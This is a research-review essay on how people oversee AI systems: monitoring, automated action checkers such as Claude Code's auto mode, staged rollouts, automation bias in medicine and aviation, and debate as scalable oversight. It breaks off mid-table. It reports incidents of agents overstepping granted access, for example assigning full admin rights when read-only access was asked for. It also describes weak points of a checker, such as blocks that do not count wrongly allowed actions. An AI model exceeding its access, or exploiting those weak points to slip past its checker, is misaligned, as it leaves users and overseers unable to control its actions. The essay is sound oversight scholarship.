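A person who monitors a machine must notice trouble, understand it and act in time without any prompt. She can catch mistakes that the machine doesn't detect, as the players did when they turned robots away from dead ends, but watching takes up her time even when nothing happens. Olsen and Wood make this point about a robot whose user doesn't trust its distance gauge. The robot works by itself, but the user isn't neglecting it while he watches it. A supervisor who actually watches 43 cars has no neglect time for anything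 else. Whether her attention would last and whether she could take over quickly enough are separate problems.

Reviewing an AI's work may also discourage the person doing it. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they periodically reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A better interface made the task more stimulating, but they still couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. The group was small, and the tutors weren't monitoring the conversations live.

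When the machine has to ask for help, its supervisor is free between requests, so one person can cover dozens of machines. The machine must then recognise when it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich described designing robots that can do this as an area of ongoing research, and current agents can do it at least partly. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

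Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Of its stops, 35 percent offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 percent sought approval or confirmation before an action. Asking which of two designs the user prefers is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent would ask before making a serious mistake. An agent told to delete old files that finds 300 of them in "Misc 2019" may have no doubts, and so see no reason to ask.

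A person can also give the wrong answer when a machine sends the right question. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB, the US transport safety board, found that an assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, and a car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. But that is limited reassurance here, because the car had requested help with the very judgement the assistant got wrong.

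Finally, the machine needs something safe to do while it waits. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A file-cleaning agent can leave the file alone, but the cars in San Francisco caused some of the harm by waiting.

Some companies have a separate program choose the exceptions, instead of the person or the agent. The coding tool Cursor uses a classifier to review actions that its standing rules don't already cover. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of those and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. That helps the user a great deal if the classifier catches most of the dangerous actions, but the low rate isn't evidence that it does, because a classifier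 that missed them all would interrupt her even less.

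## The case for setting goals and limits and leaving the actions to the AI

Once a program chooses which actions to show a person, her main job is to decide what the program should look for. Command-level oversight goes further by having her set the goal and the limits, leave the actions to the AI and judge the results afterwards.

People already govern most human work this way. A company's directors approve a budget and a strategy but never see most of the invoices. A homeowner who hires an electrician can't judge the wiring and is out while he installs it. She relies on an agreed price, the building code, an inspector and her right to withhold the last payment. None of these requires her to work as fast as the electrician or know as much as he does. But the electrician also has an income and a licence to lose, and an AI agent has neither.

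Reading everything that agents produce is already impractical at Anthropic, which builds them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. They have turned to building tools that show what the agents are doing.

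### Fewer decisions than actions

Decisions such as which team owns a piece of data are far rarer in a software project than changes to its code. Gholinejad argues in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) that people can still judge those decisions when they can no longer read every change. A program can then check each change against the recorded decisions.

Gholinejad models what happens if people rely on reading alone. Agents make r changes a day, and people can read c of them. Each change draws on k pieces of written knowledge about the project, and each piece has a probability s of being out of date. A reader who looks at a change built on outdated knowledge catches it with probability d. The number that escape each day is:

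escapes = r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd)

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the k pieces is out of date. The share of changes that people read, ρ, is 1 until the agents' changes exceed the readers' capacity, and c/r after that.

Suppose a team can read 100 changes a day, and use Gholinejad's illustrative values of k = 5, s = 5 percent and d = 80 percent. At 100 changes a day, four or five faulty changes escape. At 1,000 a day, the team reads only a tenth of them, and about 208 faulty changes escape. An automated check of all 1,000 that caught 90 percent of the faulty changes would let about 23 through. Without any automated check, the 208 would fall to about 45 if the written records were kept current enough to lower s to 1 percent.

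Much of the advantage depends on the 90 percent figure, which is an assumption. A change built on outdated knowledge may also be harmless. Gholinejad concedes that a check can't catch a change that agrees with an outdated record, and reports no measured benefit from the tool the paper presents. Regardless of these caveats, the share of changes that people can read falls because their capacity is fixed.

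*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, to argue for a similar division of labour. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. An unaided person can't match the variety of an agent's behaviour, so people should set boundaries and machines should handle what happens inside them.

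An agent's possible behaviours seem very hard to count, so the law works better as a warning than as a measurement. It also explains why limits on access are so useful. If the file-cleaning agent has no network connection, it can't send the contracts to anyone, and the office manager doesn't have to list the ways it might try.

### The parts, as they appear in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to approve most commands by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the human approver. According to Anthropic's user guide, *permission modes*, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

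Auto mode and the settings around it contain all the main parts of command-level oversight:

| Part | How it appears in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Stated objective | The user's request, or a plan she has approved |
| Forbidden actions | Certain categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the check always refuses |
| Restricted access | An optional sandbox, which limits what a command can reach once it runs |
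| Automated check on single actions | A second AI model, which allows or blocks an action before it runs |
| Escalation | A return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session |
| Later audit | The user's review of the finished code |
| Withdrawal | A setting that lets administrators turn auto mode off for everyone |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review the edits afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

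The checker is a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

The user's request both sets the agent's goal and limits what it may do. Suppose she asks it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tries to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this, since she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. In a case inside Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The check blocked that too. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

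Escalation is the weakest part of this design. Three blocks in a row are a sign that the agent keeps trying things the check won't allow. They don't identify cases where the check's verdict is uncertain, and a dangerous action that it wrongly allows doesn't add to the count. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so an agent that has misunderstood its task may get further before anybody notices. Claude Code does handle a missing verdict or an absent user safely. If a check run on Anthropic's server returns no verdict, the action doesn't go ahead, and an unattended session ends when it reaches the limit on blocks.

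Many users had stopped approving actions well before the default changed. Anthropic found that 62 percent had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For those users, auto mode added oversight. Anthropic says auto mode also stopped more dangerous commands than human approvers did in its tests. It still misses some, and the company advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

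### Do people judge plans better than single actions?

The best evidence for moving people's attention to goals and limits is Anthropic's report that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. The user can accept the plan and let Claude work, accept it but review each edit, or tell Claude what to change. Anthropic takes the difference in rejection rates as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

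Plans may simply contain more to object to. If a user would reject 3 percent of single steps, and her objections were independent, she would object to something in about 39 percent of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97^16). That would explain the whole difference even if she reviewed plans no more carefully than steps. Plans would still have some advantage, because she would make one decision instead of sixteen.

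Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. A user may send back a plan as an ordinary part of drafting, perhaps because she has thought of a better idea, whereas she usually refuses a command because she thinks it is wrong. Most commands are routine, and a 3 percent refusal rate could be right if 3 percent of the commands were bad. To separate how carefully people check proposals from how good the proposals are, a researcher would have to plant the same flaw in plans and in single commands and count how often people caught it.

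The figures therefore show that people are willing to change a plan. That has some value, because an overseer who never says no isn't directing anything. But the figures don't show that people catch more of the serious mistakes, and even a sensible plan can have a gap that nobody notices, as the office manager's rules did.

One experiment suggests, less reassuringly, that an AI agent's recommendations can sway people's higher-level decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. If the recommendation had made no difference, they would have chosen that option about half the time at most, because it was picked at random from at least two.

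Following a recommendation does little harm when the options are equally good. But under command-level oversight, people are meant to decide what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. If the agent also proposes the goal, a person can approve it in good faith without having chosen it. Writing down the goal before seeing the agent's suggestion would guard against this, but it would mean ignoring advice that might have been useful.

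### Loosening oversight by stages

An organisation can hand over the actions gradually. Utah is testing this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults based on facial images and other clinical data.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions for up to 500 patients and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a sample each week.

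Accounts of the details differ. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, two physicians approve each case in the first stage and a 10 percent sample each month in the last. In that account, a physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

From the first day, the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These limits stay in place as the checking loosens. To reach the next stage, the company must show 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written permission.

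These conditions are real but not very demanding. Nolla Health says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, which is slightly above the target. The physicians in the first stage also judge prescriptions that the AI has already written, so automation bias could raise their agreement. If 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for skin creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be weak evidence for a drug such as a blood thinner.

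If the AI wrote ten wrong prescriptions in a month, physicians who checked a random 10 percent of all prescriptions would have a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the wrong ones. Reviewing every side effect helps with mistakes that patients notice, but it helps less when the AI treats some other skin condition as acne and the patient merely fails to improve.

Critics objected to this kind of schedule before the acne pilot began. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 about an earlier pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) of designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

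That accurately describes the last stage. Whether it is a fault depends on what continuous review would have caught, which the earlier stages can help to show. If physicians overturn one prescription in 500, and for minor reasons, reviewing them all uses time that other patients need. But the 95 percent target would allow them to overturn one in 20, and at that rate their reasons matter much more than the percentage.

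The state keeps the power to withdraw the system. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, the state audits each test using reports that the company must supply, and can end an agreement at any time. The department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla Health to the activities in its written proposal for twelve months. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. This partly answers the worry about the electrician, because the company that runs the AI has something to lose even though the AI doesn't, and the company can change the AI.

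### Mission command

Armies have long had to direct people whom headquarters cannot watch. Under mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The method suits situations in which detailed orders would be out of date by the time they arrived and the officer on the spot knows more than the general. People overseeing AI that is faster and knows more face the same gaps in speed and knowledge.

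Under US Army doctrine, mission command depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. A commander who has trained with a lieutenant for a year has some idea how the lieutenant will interpret an ambiguous order. With an AI system, the commander has test results, which may not cover the current situation. An AI system can also repeat the same mistake across hundreds of targets before anyone reads a report, whereas a lieutenant who misreads an order usually makes one mistake at a time.

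US policy on autonomous weapons allows command-level oversight. The Defense Department's directive, revised in 2023, requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A weapon must keep its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. People can therefore exercise judgement when approving the design and setting the limits, as well as at the moment of attack.

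In *Losing the Loop*, an article for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that as autonomy increases, human judgement moves earlier, into design and policy, and people deliberate less at the point of action. They see the danger in people becoming passive and responsibility spreading so widely that nobody clearly holds it, not in greater autonomy itself. At that point, they argue, command begins to fragment. They also regret the loss of friction, the delays and obstacles that used to force commanders to stop and think.

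Defenders of command-level oversight can cite the same article in reply. Its definition of meaningful involvement includes authority over a system's design, provided that people remain active and informed. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human decisions at set thresholds, interpretable outputs, auditable logs, and levels of autonomy that commanders adjust to the risk. A commander who reads last night's log, narrows the search area and answers the system's queries is hardly passive, even if she doesn't approve individual strikes.

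The reply describes how command ought to work, but the article offers no trial showing that officers keep working that way. The thresholds for consulting the commander also have to be set correctly. If a system must consult her only when it expects more than ten civilian casualties, an attack that it wrongly expects to harm nobody will go ahead without her.

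## The case that a human checker adds little when the AI knows more

Approval, live monitoring and command all work only if a person improves on what the AI would have done alone. Some researchers doubt that people usually do. A better system makes fewer mistakes, and a person who knows less than the system may not recognise the ones that remain.

### Oversight as false reassurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by having somebody click "approve". Officials often use their discretion badly.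 In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. None of the documents defines "meaningful", and explaining the algorithm's output, a popular remedy, can make people trust a wrong answer more.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a tool that the agency wouldn't trust without a human check. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it can't change any.

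Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of each decision, so his criticism applies mainly to in-the-loop oversight. He still wants algorithms to be supervised. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human check it proposes will work, and win public approval before it starts. This is close to command-level oversight, with the public sharing command.

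Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, yet early headlines blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

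The safety driver may have been streaming a television programme, so she was hardly blameless. Elish claims only that the person who gets the blame may not be the person who had control. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose manufacturer got the blame when it gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' pain, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the story became public.

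If a company can shift blame for accidents onto a human checker, it has a reason to keep the checker even if they prevent no accidents. Misplaced blame doesn't prove that a check is useless, though, since a checker could prevent nine accidents and be blamed unfairly for the tenth.

### Two errors with a machine's help

The main psychological evidence for the sceptics is automation bias. It takes two forms, errors of commission (following the machine's wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine didn't flag).

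*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both errors that her team published in 1999. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

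At six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent of the time.

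The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But always following the aid would have produced 88. The students responded correctly in between five and six of the 12 cases where the aid failed, but wrongly in about five of the 88 where it was right, so their judgement added less than one correct response in a hundred.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator trial in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

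Bad advice may mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate under either label. Replacing the AI with a human expert may therefore not remove the problem, although an AI can give the same bad advice to far more people.

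### Doctors shown wrong advice

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

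Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

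The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the second group didn't get. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) included a comparison with no AI in a larger study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent of the time when they saw its prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the drop. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

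*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the AI was simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to a working clinic.

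Help from a real, accurate AI system can correct many more errors than it causes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final answer matched its mistake. Only 12 of the 93 were correct diagnoses that became wrong when the pathologist adopted the AI's error, since in the other 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. AI help turned 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones.

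The pathologists showed little automation bias, since they rarely abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they tended to fail on the same cases as the AI, and a checker who finds the same cases hard will miss most of the errors even if she ignores the AI completely.

### Are the two better together?

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled more than a hundred studies. Wilson and colleagues report that it found people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them hurt performance on decision tasks but helped on tasks that involved creating something. It also hurt performance when the AI was better than the person, and helped when the AI wasn't better.

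Requiring a human-AI pair to beat the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard, and a pair can fail it while still doing better than the person would alone. But it is the right standard for an organisation that already has an AI more accurate than its staff and is deciding whether to add a checker. The result is less informative about agents, because advising a person on a single decision is different from carrying out a long task under that person's supervision.

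*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a well-known medical trial, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only the usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it, which is not a significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

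Later results for doctors working with AI are somewhat better. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a second trial managed patients better with GPT-4 but took longer, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. The combination did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Meta-analyses published in 2026 also found mixed results. So far, AI seems to improve doctors' performance more reliably than doctors improve the AI's, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

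*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports one exception. In this randomised trial, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than students working alone or the model alone.

### Why overriding a better system costs accuracy

A competent person can make a good system worse. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI that gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. The caseworker who checks it would get 800 right on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

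The checker will disagree with the AI in 260 cases. She is right in 80 of them and the AI is right in the other 180. If she overrides it every time, she corrects 80 decisions and introduces 180 errors, so the office gets 800 right instead of 900. If she overrides half of the disagreements at random, it gets 850. With only two possible answers, overriding helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides, and here she is right in 31 percent.

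If a new version of the AI gets 990 right, the caseworker will disagree with it in 206 cases and be right in only eight of them, or about 4 percent, even though her own accuracy hasn't changed. Her overrides become much more harmful because the AI improved, which is the pattern in the meta-analysis.

Private information can reverse the result. In the example with the first AI, the caseworker might have seen something the AI hasn't in 60 of the 1,000 cases, such as a letter the applicant brought to the counter. The AI might get 30 of these right and the caseworker 57, while she is still right 80 percent of the time in the other 940.

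| What the caseworker does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Accepts every AI decision | 900 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 809 |
| Overrides only where she has seen the letter | 927 |

Alone, she would be right about 81 percent of the time, well below the AI, but she can still raise its accuracy if she steps in only where she knows more. Being able to recognize those cases matters more than her overall accuracy. A letter makes them easy to recognize, but a vague feeling that something is off doesn't unless somebody has checked how often such feelings are right.

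The example also assumes that each decision has a right answer that somebody can eventually look up. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this assumption suited older police software, such as face matching, but doesn't suit general-purpose language models. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. To check for this, an officer would have to read the full statement, which is the work the AI was meant to save. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use until there is adequate evidence of safety.

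### Loss of skill

A checker may also become less accurate because she uses the AI. The most discussed field study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

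This was an observational study that did not assign doctors or patients at random. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, for example if doctors preferred to use AI for people at higher risk. Workloads or staffing could also have changed. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so some of the drop, if the AI caused it, may reflect a habit of waiting for the highlight. The study also measured how doctors performed without AI, whereas an overseer has to catch the AI's mistakes while it is running.

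In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave operators to step in when something unusual happens, but operators who no longer do the routine work lose the practice and awareness they need to step in. Green adds that organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the people it outperformed to check its work.

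Elish sees this irony in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had mainly flown highly automated Airbus planes, where they spent more time monitoring than flying. Yet Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Pilots may have become worse at handling emergencies while emergencies became so much rarer that passengers were still safer.

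Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has fewer reasons to look for evidence or work through a problem herself, and she adopts shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

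They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the output. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more output like that, with even less of the detail that an alert overseer would need.

The evidence does not fully support the thesis. Much of it concerns people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people whose job was to supervise it. The feedback loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

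Their remedies include having an overseer regularly do the underlying task without AI, record her own view before she sees the AI's, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many she catches. This would show whether her skill was fading, though some employers would be tempted to use the results to judge her performance instead.

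### What a checker can still contribute

The sceptics' case is weakest where people know something the AI doesn't. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a program that scored the risk to children.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases with advice from an AI that performed well on most patients but less well on complex ones. Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, whereas always following that recommendation would have produced it 31.8 percent of the time.

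They did this mostly by adjusting poor advice. When the recommendation was weak, they often picked a similar option, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. They also showed some automation bias, choosing the AI's exact recommendation about 19 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. Unaided physicians chose the best treatment 47.1 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with AI. The physicians' contribution was therefore large and the AI's uncertain, but the AI was weaker than the physicians in these cases.

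A checker doesn't always need to know more than the AI, because some mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5 percent of a medical model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details. One response reported a feature that the patient's heart scan didn't explicitly mention. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught such errors, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. This kind of check requires only the patient's file and enough time to compare it with the answer. It doesn't show whether AI assistance can help people catch harder mistakes.

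Withholding an AI's predictions when it is likely to be wrong, and leaving those decisions to the person, can still produce worse decisions than using no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this approach by hiding the AI's wrong predictions and telling clinicians that the model deferred to them. Hiding the predictions raised treatment accuracy from 50 to 55 percent, still below the 62 percent clinicians achieved without any AI. Clinicians also failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent unaided. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but that comparison was exploratory.

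Other defences of human checking don't depend on average accuracy. Research that Green cites finds that people consider decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Someone who loses her benefits may reasonably want an official who can listen and answer her. This is a good reason for a human decision only if the official can really change the outcome. Otherwise it is the false comfort that Green describes. But in the first benefits example, the caseworker who overrode the AI whenever they disagreed left 100 more people with the wrong decision, and those people also have a claim to fairness.

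A human check can also be worthwhile if it might prevent a single rare disaster. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, one of which would destroy a database at a cost of $5 million. A reviewer whose only power is to block actions mistakenly blocks 200 harmless ones, at a cost of $500 each. She lowers the system's accuracy, because she makes 200 mistakes and prevents at most one. But her mistakes cost $100,000 in total, so, ignoring her salary, she is worth having if her chance of stopping the disaster is above 2 percent.

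That is a low bar if the dangerous action is a plain command to delete the live database, although Skitka's students missed two in five of the problems that their aid didn't flag. If the danger is a flaw that the reviewer couldn't find even in a week, she may have almost no chance of stopping it, and blocking 200 harmless actions would then be a pure loss.

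## Whether AI assistance lets people judge work beyond their own knowledge

A reviewer who couldn't find a flaw in a week might confirm it in ten minutes if another AI showed her where to look. Methods that use AI assistance in this way, so that a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, are called scalable oversight. The judge may be a person, or a less capable AI model that people have more reason to trust.

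Approval, live monitoring and command all depend on AI assistance once the AI being overseen knows more than its overseer. The question is whether this assistance leads the overseer to the right verdict or only to a more confident one.

### How a debate works

The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a strong AI model take opposite sides of a question. Each gives an opening argument, then they reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks a winner. When developers use debate to train a model, the winning side gets the reward, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

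Debate should favour the truth if lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose the file-cleaning agent claims that none of the 40,000 files is a contract the company must keep. The office manager can't read them all, but she only has to check the one file that an opposing AI names. If the claim is false, the opposing AI can name a contract, such as "scan_0417.pdf", and she can open it and see the signatures. If the claim is true, there is no such contract to name.

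Many disputes can't be reduced to a question that a lay judge can answer. Two AIs that disagree about whether a drug damaged a patient's liver may end up disagreeing about five laboratory results, each as hard for a lay judge to assess as the original question.

Theorists look for rules under which a limited judge can still reach the right verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, presents a protocol with guarantees that hold even in the worst case. Only experiments can show whether real judges are good enough for such guarantees to matter.

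Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the common version, the researchers assign the AI an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the AI is right half the time. In open consultancy, the AI defends the answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI at work and is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

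### What people gained from debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, a judge had to decide whether American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

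In the basic experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
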